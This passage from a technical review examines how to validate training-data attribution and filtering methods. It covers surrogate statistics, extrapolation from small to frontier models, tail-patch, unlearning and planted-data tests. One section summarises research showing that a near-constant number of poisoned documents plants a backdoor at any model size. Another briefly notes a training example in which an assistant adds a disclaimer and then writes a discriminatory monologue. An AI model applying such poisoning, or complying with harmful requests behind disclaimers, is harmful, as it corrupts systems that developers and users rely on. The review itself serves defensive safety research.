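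This calculation assumes a straight-line relationship and normally distributed errors. Hsiao and Parast's method does not require a straight line. In one of their simulations, the true probability of harm was 7.8%. Their method estimated 8.2% on average, but a version limited to straight lines estimated 84%.

With real data, the estimates were too uncertain to be useful. Hsiao and Parast treated 26 psychiatrists in a set of schizophrenia trials as separate studies, then predicted the results of two others. The method gave a 15% probability of harm for one, which was a case of the surrogate paradox, and 2% for the other, where the treatment improved both measures. They take this as a sign that the method can tell such cases apart, but the standard errors were above 30 percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

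### A feasible design for attribution

A study of this kind is affordable because every setting in it can be small. The following design is illustrative.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Settings | 24, from six training recipes with four behaviours each. Three recipes fine-tune 7-billion-parameter models from different families, and three pretrain 1-billion-parameter models on different data. |
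| Interventions | Six in each setting: removing the highest-scoring 1% and 5% of documents, the lowest-scoring 5%, one whole source, and random sets of 1% and 5% |
| Training runs | Eight seeds for each intervention and eight with nothing removed |
| Proxy | Measured for every intervention, using runs that play no part in measuring the retraining effect |
| Behaviour | The rate in sampled answers, with people checking the grader on answers from both filtered and unfiltered models |

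Each setting takes 56 runs, so the study takes 1,344. At the prices used earlier, the 672 fine-tuning runs would cost about $90 in total. Pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens costs about $200, so the other 672 runs would cost about $135,000. If the proxy is a smaller model, it needs another 1,344 runs, at a small fraction of the price. All this training would cost less than a thousandth as much as one frontier run, though grading 5,000 answers from each run would add to the total.

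The behaviours should include some with few sources, such as a planted falsehood, and some with many, such as flattery. Some should be rare enough to resemble the problem the developer faces. Filters that do nothing, or make the behaviour worse, are also worth including. Buyse and colleagues point out that a treatment's varying effects can show whether a surrogate is valid even if the treatment doesn't work on average.

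The 24 settings are not fully independent because four settings share each recipe. If most of the variation lies between recipes, the study is closer to one with six settings, for which the table above gives a threshold of 13 points instead of 8. Researchers should prefer adding another recipe to adding another behaviour. They should also test predictions by leaving out all four settings from one recipe, fitting the regression to the remaining 20, and repeating this for each recipe.

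A report of the results should give:

- every pair of effects, with standard errors, on the scale that the decision will use
- the slope and intercept, and how much each varies between settings
- R²_trial with its confidence interval, before and after correction for noise
- the surrogate threshold effect, including estimation error, and how many of the tested filters exceeded it
- how often the measured effect fell inside the 95% prediction interval when the researchers left out its recipe
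- every case in which the proxy improved and the target got worse
- the LDS in each setting, if the proxy is a set of attribution scores

If the threshold were above nearly all the effects in the study, the proxy could not support a decision, however high its R². Even a low threshold applies only to settings like the ones tested. Those settings do not include a model a thousand times larger, so a developer who wants to use the result for a frontier model also needs evidence about how the relationship changes with scale.

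## Extending a small-model result to a frontier model

A regression across 24 small settings can predict the retraining effect in another setting of the same kind. To use it for a frontier model, a developer must assume that the relationship between the proxy and the target holds at a much larger scale. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by training small and larger language models on the same data. But the largest models in these studies used 5,000 to more than a million times less compute than a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations.

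### Exchangeability and transport

Predicting the result of a new trial from earlier ones requires exchangeability, which means that before seeing any results, analysts have no reason to expect the new trial's slope and intercept to differ from the others in a particular direction. Formally, if b₁ to b_N are the slopes in the tested settings and b₀ is the slope in the new one, reordering them must not change their joint probability distribution. Another fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model plausibly meets this condition, but a frontier model does not. It lies far outside the range of scales tested, and analysts have reason to expect a difference because large models learn from text that small ones cannot use and each document makes up a smaller share of their training data.

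A surrogate relationship found for one type of treatment may not carry over to another. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* (Papanikos, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes an early analysis of colorectal cancer trials, all of modern chemotherapy, in which treatment effects on the time before the cancer progressed predicted effects on survival well. The relationship was weaker in a later analysis that added newer, targeted drugs.

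To handle such cases, Papanikos and colleagues let the slope for each class of drugs either come from a distribution shared with other classes or be unrelated to theirs. The data determine the weight on each possibility. This works when there are some survival results for the class. A frontier model has no measured retraining effects, so the weight would stay where the analyst set it.

*Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* describes a relationship across treatments that allows prediction for a new one. It assumes an intercept of zero, so two treatments with the same average effect on the surrogate also have the same average effect on the true endpoint. The health-advice company's case histories break this assumption, because removing them changes the larger model but not the small one. If more kinds of document start to matter as models grow, the intercept will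 move further from zero.

Applying a result to a population that differs from the one studied is called transport. If a drug works less well in older patients, analysts can transport a trial's result to an older population by giving its older patients more weight, provided that the trial included enough of them. No attribution study includes models near 10²⁶ operations, so there is nothing to reweight. Researchers have to model how the slope changes with scale instead:

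b = c₀ + c₁ log₁₀ C + u

Here C is the training compute, c₁ is the change in slope for each tenfold increase in compute, and u is the variation that scale does not explain. Now only u has to be exchangeable, which is a more plausible assumption, but the developer must also assume that the straight line continues well beyond the data.

### Small and large models trained on the same data

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on 10 different training distributions. Six were samples of existing collections, such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. Selection algorithms produced the other four, one of which deliberately contained text expected to hurt performance. The largest model had 760 million parameters, and the proxy models ranged from 40 million to 760 million. For each of six test sets, the researchers compared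 the proxies' losses with the largest model's across the 10 distributions.

The losses of a proxy with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of the largest model, although the proxy took 175 times less compute to train. (The paper's appendix gives 80 million parameters and 85 times less compute for the same comparison.) The losses of the smallest proxy, which took 370 times less compute, still correlated well on four of the test sets, but less well on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, some proxies answered no better than chance, but their losses still correlated with the large model's.

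These distributions differ from each other far more than a filtered dataset differs from the original. At any model size, a model trained on books and one trained on computer code will have very different losses on ordinary prose. A few such contrasts can produce a high correlation across 10 points. As in the pooling problem, the correlation may be much lower among datasets that differ only by a small group of documents.

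Khaddaj and colleagues came closer to testing filters, using image classifiers with about 0.7 million and 45 million parameters. They removed up to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen at random, by attribution score or by similarity to a test image. In other runs they removed up to 75% of the images in the test image's class. The small classifier's margin on the test image was close to a linear function of the large one's, but they reported this for only four test images.

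They also tested whether attribution scores computed on a small model predict the results of retraining a large one. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, scores from the largest classifier had an LDS of 0.21, and scores from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19. Training noise lowers both figures by about the same factor, so the small models' scores were roughly 90% as good as the large model's own, which were not very good. The researchers warn that better attribution methods might lose more accuracy when applied to small models.

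Using the scores to select data worked less well. The researchers scored a pool of text with proxies of different sizes, then trained the 760-million-parameter model on the text each proxy favoured. Every selection beat a random one on two tests, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. A proxy can therefore become less useful for choosing data at a fourfold gap, even though proxies can track the large model's losses at a 175-fold gap.

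*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often small models correctly predict which of two training corpora will produce the better large model. It trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora, some of which were filtered or mixed versions of others. It used three seeds for each combination and tested the models on 10 multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 80% of pairs, the corpus that gave the better model at 150 million parameters also gave the better one at 1 billion, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

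An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a Kendall's τ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If the results follow a joint normal distribution, that implies an R² of about 0.65. This is almost the same as in the earlier example, where the proxy had to improve by 7.4 points before one could be confident of any benefit. A proxy that is usually right about which corpus is better can still be too imprecise to predict a filter's effect.

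Ranking corpora at one small size must fail whenever one corpus overtakes another at a larger size. Scaling laws could in principle predict such crossovers. For each corpus, one fits the loss L to the compute C using several small models, then converts the predicted loss into accuracy:

L(C) = A/C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

The constants A, α, E, a, b, k and L₀ come from fitting the curves to the small models' results. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this approach, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. They saw the measured curves cross often but could not easily separate true crossovers from noise. Fitting a separate trend for each dataset therefore does not guarantee a better extrapolation, even to a model of only 1 billion parameters.

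### Why the ranking depends on the learning rate

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every corpus of a given model size. Developers usually tune these settings to the data, and the best dataset under fixed settings may not be the best after tuning. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, tested this with 23 data recipes that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of repeated text. In one comparison, similar to comparing filtered and unfiltered text, they trained a 125-million-parameter model on a web corpus and on a version of it with stricter removal of repeated text. The original corpus was better at one learning rate, but the stricter version was better when the rate was slightly higher.

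The effect of a single training step explains how this can happen. With learning rate η, a step changes the loss on the test data by approximately

−η ∇L_testᵀ∇L_train + (η²/2) ∇L_trainᵀ H ∇L_train

where H is the Hessian of the test loss. The first term measures how well the training data's gradient aligns with the test data's. The second measures the harm from taking a large step on a curved surface. Suppose that a step on dataset A changes the loss by −η + 10η² and a step on dataset B changes it by −0.8η + 2η². At η = 0.01, A is better, with changes of −0.0090 and −0.0078. At η = 0.05, B is better, with changes of −0.025 for A and −0.035 for B.

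Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training proxies with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, so that the first term dominates. They compared the proxies' rankings with those from larger models tuned separately for each recipe. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. At low enough learning rates, it rose above 0.92 for proxies from three model families, and above 0.95 between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target. When the team trained the large model on only the top few recipes chosen by standard proxies, the best of these could have a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe overall.

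They also prove a version of the result for random-feature models, in which only the last layer learns and the other layers keep their random starting values. If such a model is wide enough and its learning rate low enough, it will very probably rank two datasets in the same order as an infinitely wide model would. Unlike a correlation alone, this gives a reason to expect rankings to hold at larger scales. But the theorem covers only the order of the datasets, not the size of the difference between them, and language models, unlike random-feature models, change their internal features as they learn.

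A low learning rate is also less suitable for measuring behaviour than for measuring loss. A proxy that has barely learned to write will not give dangerous advice, so its rate of dangerous answers cannot show the effect of a filter. Because the first term is a sum over training examples, the effects of individual examples should nearly add up at a very low learning rate. The proxy would miss redundancy, such as the many articles on Marie Curie's birthplace, and combinations, such as the two halves of a recipe.

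### A behaviour with few sources

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They found that an attacker could plant a backdoor by adding about the same number of poisoned documents to the training data at every model size. They scaled the training data with model size at the standard ratio, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning.

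This is the best evidence that the effect of a specific group of documents can carry over to larger language models. The largest of these models used about 470 times as much compute as the smallest, and extrapolating from the documents' share of the data would have wrongly predicted that the backdoor would fade. The result also matters for experimental design, because a team that removes 1% of the data at every scale removes more documents from the larger datasets. The team must therefore decide whether to hold the number or the share constant.

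Backdoors are an unusually favourable case, because almost no other text teaches a model to respond to the trigger. A larger dataset is likely to contain more independent sources of flattery or bad medical advice, so removing a fixed group of them should matter less, as in attribution decay. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, so a result from the end of pretraining may not hold after later training stages.

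### What these studies leave untested

The table compares the largest model in each study with a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations. For two of the studies, the compute is calculated from the model and dataset sizes.

| Study | Largest model | Operations | Tenfold steps to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues | 760 million parameters | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 6.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 5.9 |
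| Magnusson and colleagues | 1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 5.2 |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 2 × 10²² | 3.7 |

The three studies that compare ordinary datasets stop at 1 billion parameters. They also measure average loss, or accuracy over many questions, and neither is much like the rate of a rare misbehaviour. If a model misbehaves in one answer in 10,000 and filtering its training data halves that rate, detecting the difference at two standard errors takes about 240,000 answers each from the filtered and unfiltered models. A small model may misbehave at a different rate or not at all.

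Measuring probabilities instead of answers can help with behaviours that small models do not yet show. On two coding benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' accuracy was nearly useless for choosing between corpora, because almost all their answers were wrong. The probability these models gave to correct answers predicted the better corpus about 80% of the time, but using probabilities made little difference on two mathematics benchmarks. On HellaSwag and two other benchmarks, small models gave no useful signal below a certain amount of compute, and predictions improved steadily above it. A team that sees no effect in a small model therefore can't tell whether the training documents don't matter or the model is still below the threshold.

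### Reinforcement learning

None of these studies tests reinforcement learning, in which removing data changes what the model later generates. Suppose an early example raises the rate of dangerous answers by 2 percentage points. The grader then penalises the model more often during training, which lowers the final rate by 3 points. Removing the example lowers the final rate by 2 points if the later data stay fixed, but raises it by 1 point if the model generates new data, because the extra penalties are also removed.

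Rege proves that the effect with new data equals the expected effect with fixed data plus a correction for the change in what the model generates. In the example, the correction is 3 points. It could vary greatly with scale. A small model that never gives a dangerous answer is never penalised for one, so its correction would be zero even if the frontier model's were large. Most of the methods for reinforcement learning that Rege surveys either hold the later data fixed or follow the changes for only a short time.

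Records of the original training run are enough to estimate the full effect if two conditions hold. The model must influence later data only through its own choices, whose probabilities are known, and the original model must have had some chance of making every choice the changed model would make. The estimate then gives more weight to records that the changed model would have been more likely than the original to produce. Training a language model on fixed prompts with a fixed grader roughly meets these conditions, but training on conversations with users does not, because users may change what they ask as the model changes.

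Even in the favourable case, the weights multiply over all the answers in a run. Suppose removing an example changes the log-probability of each of 1,000 answers by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The logarithm of the combined weight then has a standard deviation of 3.2. If it is normally distributed, a developer would need about 22,000 recorded runs to get as much information as one run with the changed model would give, and a frontier developer usually has one recorded run.

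### Extrapolating the slope

Suppose a team tests several filters on a fixed small model and on larger models at several levels of compute. At the highest level, each one-point drop in the small model's rate of bad behaviour corresponds to a 0.8-point drop in the larger model's. This slope falls by 0.1 for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of 0.1. After k more tenfold increases, the predicted slope is 0.8 − 0.1k, with a standard error of 0.1k.

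After three steps, the slope is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.3, so its 95% interval runs from −0.09 to 1.09. The table also gives the surrogate threshold effect, calculated with the earlier residual standard deviation of 3 points.

| Tenfold steps beyond the largest model tested | Predicted slope | 95% interval | Surrogate threshold effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | Treated as exact | 7.4 |
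| 1 | 0.7 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.21 to 0.99 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.09 to 1.09 | None |
| 6 | 0.2 | −0.98 to 1.38 | None |

No threshold exists after three steps, because the slope's standard error of 0.3 is more than 0.5/1.96 = 0.26. The margin of error is therefore always larger than the predicted benefit, and the developer can't be 95% confident that a filter will help the frontier model at all, however well it works on the small model.

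The small model's result is still some evidence, because after three steps the slope has only about a 5% chance of being negative. But three steps is optimistic. The largest model in the study would need 10²³ operations to be that close to a frontier model, five times as many as any model in the studies above. The 1-billion-parameter models in the feasible design described earlier are almost six steps away, and at that distance the chance of a negative slope is about 37%.

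These figures also understate the uncertainty, because the slope of 0.8 is an estimate too. Suppose both the slope and its trend come from a regression on four levels of compute, each ten times the last, and the slope at each level has a standard error of 0.22. The trend then has a standard error of 0.1, as before, but the predicted slope after three steps has a standard error of 0.46 instead of 0.3.

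### Narrowing the interval

Training models at more scales makes the prediction more precise, and adding larger models helps more than adding smaller ones. Adding two smaller levels to this regression reduces the standard error of the predicted slope from 0.46 to 0.31. Adding two larger levels reduces it to 0.21, because the frontier model is then only one step away. If the estimate stays at 0.5 with the larger levels added, its interval becomes 0.09 to 0.91 and a threshold exists again, at about 20 points. Smaller models are much cheaper to train, but they help only if the trend is linear over the wider range. The weaker correlations of the smallest proxies in Khaddaj and colleagues' study suggest it may not be.

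The sensible design is therefore to train models at several scales and hold out the largest to test the prediction. A team could train models with 10¹⁹, 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations, write down its prediction for 10²³, and only then train the models at that scale. With 56 runs at each scale and the same prices as in the earlier design, the whole experiment would cost about $11 million, or about 6% of the cost of one frontier run. The largest scale would account for nine tenths of the total.

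The test should cover as large a gap as the real extrapolation. Predicting the result at 10²³ from models at 10²² tests one tenfold step, but the developer needs three more steps to reach 10²⁶. The team should also predict the 10²³ result using only the models at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. Papanikos and colleagues check their models by omitting each trial's final outcome in turn and predicting it from the others. For a ladder, this mostly tests predictions within the range of the data, and the frontier model is outside that range.

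A correct prediction is persuasive only if it could easily have failed. With an interval from −0.09 to 1.09, almost any plausible slope would count as a success. The ladder should also include different types of document and behaviour. Buyse and colleagues argue that differences between trials increase confidence in a surrogate when the relationship holds despite them.

A mechanism that predicts the trend would narrow the interval much more, because the developer would no longer have to estimate the trend from a few noisy measurements. If a well-tested theory established that the slope stays at 0.8 at every scale, the threshold for the frontier model would remain at 7.4 points. If the theory instead predicted that the slope falls by exactly 0.1 per step, the threshold after three steps would be 11.8 points.

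The backdoor results suggest one such theory, in which the effect of removing a fixed group of documents depends on how many other documents teach the same behaviour. If so, the slope should stay roughly constant for behaviours with few sources and fall for those whose sources multiply as the dataset grows. Researchers can test this on small models by adding a known number of independent sources to some datasets and not to others. The theory would still need to explain when a model becomes able to learn from documents that had no effect on smaller models. Otherwise, it could correctly predict the effect of documents that already matter in small models but miss those that begin to matter only in frontier models.

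## Checks used on models too large to retrain

Several checks use the large model itself, which avoids extrapolating from small models, but each replaces retraining with something else. Researchers give the model one extra training step on the documents that an attribution method scores highly, or make it unlearn them. They also ask another language model whether those documents look relevant, or test whether the method can find documents they planted.

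### The tail-patch score

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced the tail-patch score. For each of the ten highest-ranked documents, they give the finished model one training step on that document and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They then average the results. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses a faster version that takes a single step on one batch of all the top documents.

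For a plain gradient step with learning rate η on k documents, the change in the answer's log-probability f is approximately

−(η/k) Σ ∇f(θ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θ)

where the sum runs over the k documents. This is the influence formula without the inverse Hessian, so tail-patch can make harmful documents look helpful, as happened in Koh and Liang's digit classifier.

An extra training step also measures what the model can learn from a document now, which may differ from what it learned from that document during training. In Chang and colleagues' results, the top documents raised the answer's probability by 1.42% for facts the model got wrong, but by only 0.69% for facts it got right. Yet those documents had evidently not taught the model the facts it got wrong. Even a document that was never in the training data could get a high score. A model that is already certain where Marie Curie was born, on the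 other hand, will barely respond to another article about her birthplace, although removing all such articles from the training data could make it lose the fact.

### LoRIF

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) makes the main argument for using tail-patch on large models. Its method, also called LoRIF, is a form of influence function that uses fewer resources. Earlier methods such as LoGRA store a compressed gradient for every training example so that they can answer new queries without recomputing the gradients. Loading these gradients takes most of the time needed to answer a query.

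LoRIF stores each layer's compressed gradient as two thin matrices whose product approximates the full matrix. If the two are a single column and a single row, a 100-by-100 matrix takes 200 numbers instead of 10,000. LoRIF also simplifies the Hessian by keeping only the directions in which the training gradients vary most. These savings let it start from larger matrices, which preserve more of the original gradient.

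Li and colleagues computed both LDS and tail-patch scores for several methods, at various settings, on GPT-2-small, which has 124 million parameters. Plotting one score against the other put the methods close to a straight line, except for representation similarity, which compares the model's internal activations. They concluded that tail-patch "can serve as a faithful metric" on frontier models, and used it on the open models OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-70B.

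The table gives their best results for four methods. GradDot is an influence function without the Hessian. The last column is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how relevant the top-ranked example was.

| Method | LDS on GPT-2-small | Tail-patch on OLMo-3-7B | Relevance on OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.01 | 0.14% | 2.83 |
| GradDot | 0.06 | 0.41% | Not reported |
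| LoGRA | 0.31 | 0.55% | 2.49 |
| LoRIF | 0.34 | 0.99% | 3.04 |

On Apertus-70B, LoRIF scored 0.39% and LoGRA 0.18%. The tests on both large models used their fine-tuning data, of 2.2 million and 3.8 million examples, so they don't show how well the methods work on pretraining data.

### From one small model to a frontier model

The straight-line relationship between tail-patch and retraining scores is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from one small model and one dataset, and many of the points are the same few methods with different amounts of compression. Heavy compression discards information that a method needs to score well on either test, so it should lower both scores even if the tests otherwise have little in common.

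The line also compares methods, whereas a developer needs to compare interventions. An attribution method is like a doctor who forecasts from a patient's chart. If doctors who forecast blood pressure well also forecast strokes well, that helps in choosing a doctor, but it doesn't show that a drug that lowers blood pressure will prevent strokes. Similarly, the line may help in choosing an attribution method without showing that documents with a large tail-patch effect will have a large retraining effect.

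Even using tail-patch to choose a method is risky when the candidates work differently. Li and colleagues suspect that representation similarity departs from the line because it isn't designed to find examples that produce large parameter updates. If so, tail-patch favours gradient-based methods and is unsuitable for comparing them with probes or other activation-based methods.

The comparison between GradDot and LoGRA also casts doubt on tail-patch. GradDot's LDS on GPT-2-small was less than a fifth of LoGRA's, but its tail-patch score on the 7-billion-parameter model was three quarters of LoGRA's. The Hessian may matter less in the larger model, or tail-patch may no longer track LDS there. Distinguishing between these explanations would require retraining the larger model.

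The size of the score has no fixed meaning. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original training settings, which relied on thousands of GPUs, so they tuned the extra step by hand. They used 8 examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 48 examples with a lower learning rate for the 70-billion-parameter model. A score of 0.39% on one model therefore can't be compared with 0.99% on the other, and neither score measures how much filtering would change behaviour.

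### Retraining tests of LoRIF

Li and colleagues also ran a large leave-one-out test. They trained GPT-2-small on 1,024 passages from Wikipedia, then retrained it without each of 50 randomly chosen passages. They used 50 seeds for the full dataset and for each removal, which made 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting values and data order. They then compared each method's attribution scores with the measured changes in loss on 487 other passages. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA.

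This is good evidence that the scores predict the effects of single removals in a small dataset. But the researchers averaged each method's scores over 50 trained models, and a frontier developer usually has only one. The test also provides little evidence about tail-patch. The researchers could have used the same models to test it directly, by taking one extra training step on each of the 50 passages and comparing the 50 tail-patch effects with the 50 removal effects, but the paper reports no such comparison.

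In a second test, the researchers used all 232,585 training passages. For each of ten queries, they removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring passages and retrained the model with three seeds. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the query text worse.

| Passages removed | Change after removing LoRIF's highest | Change after removing LoRIF's lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
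| 1% | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10% | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25% | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Removing data also shortened training, but by the same amount in both columns, so the difference between the columns comes from which passages were removed. The scores clearly separated helpful groups from harmful ones.

LoRIF's advantage over LoGRA was small. Removing the top 25% of passages raised perplexity by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGRA's, and for smaller removals the difference could be due to chance. LoRIF's tail-patch score is almost double LoGRA's on a 7-billion-parameter model, but that is not a reason to expect filtering with LoRIF to work twice as well.

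### Testing tail-patch itself by retraining

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, used retraining to check tail-patch. Their method, DABGO, takes a sentence the model generated, trains one copy of the model towards it and another away from it, then ranks training passages by how differently the two copies predict them. They trained small GPT-2-style models on Wikipedia abstracts and on books, and used a version of tail-patch that ignores whether the sentence became more or less likely.

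The retraining check used four sentences generated by the model trained on books, although a figure caption mentions five queries. The model was retrained without the 20, 50 or 100 highest-ranked passages, at most 0.6% of the data. Removing DABGO's passages raised the loss on the sentences more than removing those chosen by any of three other methods. DABGO also had the highest tail-patch scores when more than a few passages were used.

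Even if the two tests were unrelated, the same method out of the four would come first in both a quarter of the time. DABGO also has an advantage on tail-patch. To a first approximation, a small training step on the sentence changes the loss on a passage by as much as the same step on the passage changes the loss on the sentence, so DABGO ranks passages by nearly the same quantity that tail-patch measures. The retraining result is independent evidence for DABGO, but four sentences are too few to validate tail-patch.

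Even the ranking of methods may change between settings. Chang and colleagues found that their method, TrackStar, had more than twice the tail-patch score of BM25, which counts shared words. In Berdoz and colleagues' Wikipedia model, with ten passages, BM25 scored 57% and TrackStar 8.9%. These results don't contradict each other, because the second study used a simplified TrackStar and complete generated sentences instead of short facts. But a developer could not have used either study to predict which method would do better in the other.

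Randomly chosen passages scored 8.8% in that test, almost the same as the passages TrackStar chose. Comparing a method with random selection is probably the best use of tail-patch. If a gradient-based method's top documents affect the model no more than random ones, and the model isn't already certain of the answer, there is little reason to trust the method's ranking in that case. The random control is essential because in the model trained on books, even random passages changed the sentence's probability by about 50%.

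### Unlearning high-scoring text

Unlearning trains a finished model to predict chosen documents badly while keeping its performance on others. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026), Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues used it to test attribution scores for the pretraining data of OLMo-3-7B. They scored 5.7 million documents by their influence on four benchmarks and grouped them into 24 topics and 24 formats. Documents about literature and social life, along with customer support documents, were influential for SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about people's feelings and motives. Technical documentation was more influential for the other three benchmarks.

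For each topic and benchmark, the researchers made the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents. As a control, they made it unlearn 200 random documents from the same topic. With three seeds, this gave 72 comparisons per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy fell after the model unlearned the high-scoring documents than after it unlearned the random ones.

| Benchmark | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95% interval |
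|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| Science and mathematics knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Science reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed clearly on one benchmark, SocialIQA, but on ARC-Challenge the high-scoring documents mattered slightly less than random ones, so Matlin and colleagues call the evidence partial. Ai2's popular account, *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), calls the experiment a "causal test" of what would happen if the researchers deleted the data, but reports only the success on SocialIQA.

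Unlearning goes further than deletion would. The researchers continued unlearning until the model predicted the 200 chosen documents as badly as it had originally predicted shuffled versions of them. A model that had never seen those documents would still predict them better than that, because they are ordinary English. Unlearning can also suppress an ability that the model would have learned from the remaining documents anyway.

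The procedure does some damage whatever the model unlearns. In a larger version of the experiment, unlearning documents from the whole corpus often reduced accuracy about as much as unlearning documents from a single topic. Without the random controls, this damage could have been mistaken for evidence that the scores were right. The controls make the SocialIQA result evidence that the high-scoring documents share something the model uses for social reasoning, but the result doesn't predict how much accuracy would fall if a developer removed those documents and retrained the model.

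The test also takes substantial compute. The whole project, including attribution, used about 37,000 GPU-hours. That is roughly a fifth of one full retraining, which would take about 175,000 GPU-hours by the earlier rule of thumb for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens.

### Relevance judged by a language model

A language model can rate how closely a top-ranked document is related to the query. Li and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 for this, with 1,000 queries for each large model. On OLMo-3-7B, it rated 18% of LoRIF's top examples completely irrelevant, compared with 32% of LoGRA's. For one question about group theory, LoGRA's top example was a request for Wonder Woman's Amazon password, while LoRIF's was a problem about matrices.

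Relevance ratings and tail-patch scores can rank methods differently. In the earlier table, representation similarity beats LoGRA on relevance, but its tail-patch score is about a quarter of LoGRA's. Li and colleagues therefore treat relevance as qualitative evidence and not as a measure of influence.

In one training example, the assistant notes its safety concerns and adds a disclaimer, then writes the discriminatory monologue that the user asked for. LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked this example first for many sensitive queries on other subjects, such as the psychological effects of verbal abuse. A judge of relevance would probably reject it, but it may have taught the model to comply after adding a disclaimer. It may instead have an unusual gradient that matches many queries. The researchers did not retrain the model without it, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

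In Dai and colleagues' grammar experiment, removing sentences without the construction hurt the model more than removing direct examples of it, which is another reason to be cautious about relevance ratings. The ratings can still help find technical faults. If nearly all the top examples for ordinary factual questions are irrelevant, a developer should look for an error in the calculation before spending money on retraining.

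### Recovering planted documents

Researchers can also add invented documents to the training data, so that they know the source of a behaviour. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (*DataDignity*, 2026) wrote 3,537 articles about things that don't exist and continued the pretraining of nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on them. For each article, the benchmark includes a decoy on the same topic and in much the same words, but without the facts needed to answer questions about the article. A method that only matches topics will tend to choose the decoy.

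The best text-search method in each test placed a correct source in its top ten results 37% of the time on average, and a ranking model trained for the task did so 52% of the time. The researchers did not test influence functions, which they regard as answering a different, causal question. Their benchmark measures whether a document supports an answer, so a method can score well without predicting the effect of removing the document.

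Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, connected recovery to retraining. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones produced emergent misalignment. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Share of the bad examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
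| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Comparing activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found more of the bad examples than comparing activations did, but retraining without the examples it selected left twice as much misalignment. Some bad examples may matter more than others, or the difference may be noise. Either way, the share of bad examples found was an imperfect predictor of the result of retraining.

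The same methods mostly failed on behaviours that nobody had planted. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an OLMo model on about 25,000 ordinary examples and tried to filter out seven habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, with refusing harmful requests the exception, removing the 10% or 25% of examples that a method ranked highest worked no better than removing random ones.

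The scores may not have been the problem. Training only on coding problems also produced the habits, though some were weaker. The researchers suspect that the model had already learned many of these habits in an earlier training stage and that almost any fine-tuning brought them out. In that case, no small group of examples was responsible. Tests with planted data cannot check for this, because planting the data ensures that a responsible group exists.

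A method's failure to find planted data is more informative than its success. If it cannot find a few hundred planted documents that retraining has confirmed to cause a behaviour, a developer shouldn't rely on it to rule out similar documents as a cause.

### Choosing a method's settings

A poor result on any of these checks may come from badly chosen settings. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that increasing the damping λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled one influence function's LDS. The best settings differed between datasets and models, so a developer can't simply copy them from a paper.

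To choose λ without retraining, Wang and colleagues compute

ξ(λ) = t₂ / √(t₁t₃), where tₖ = ∇fᵀ (F + λI)⁻ᵏ F ∇f

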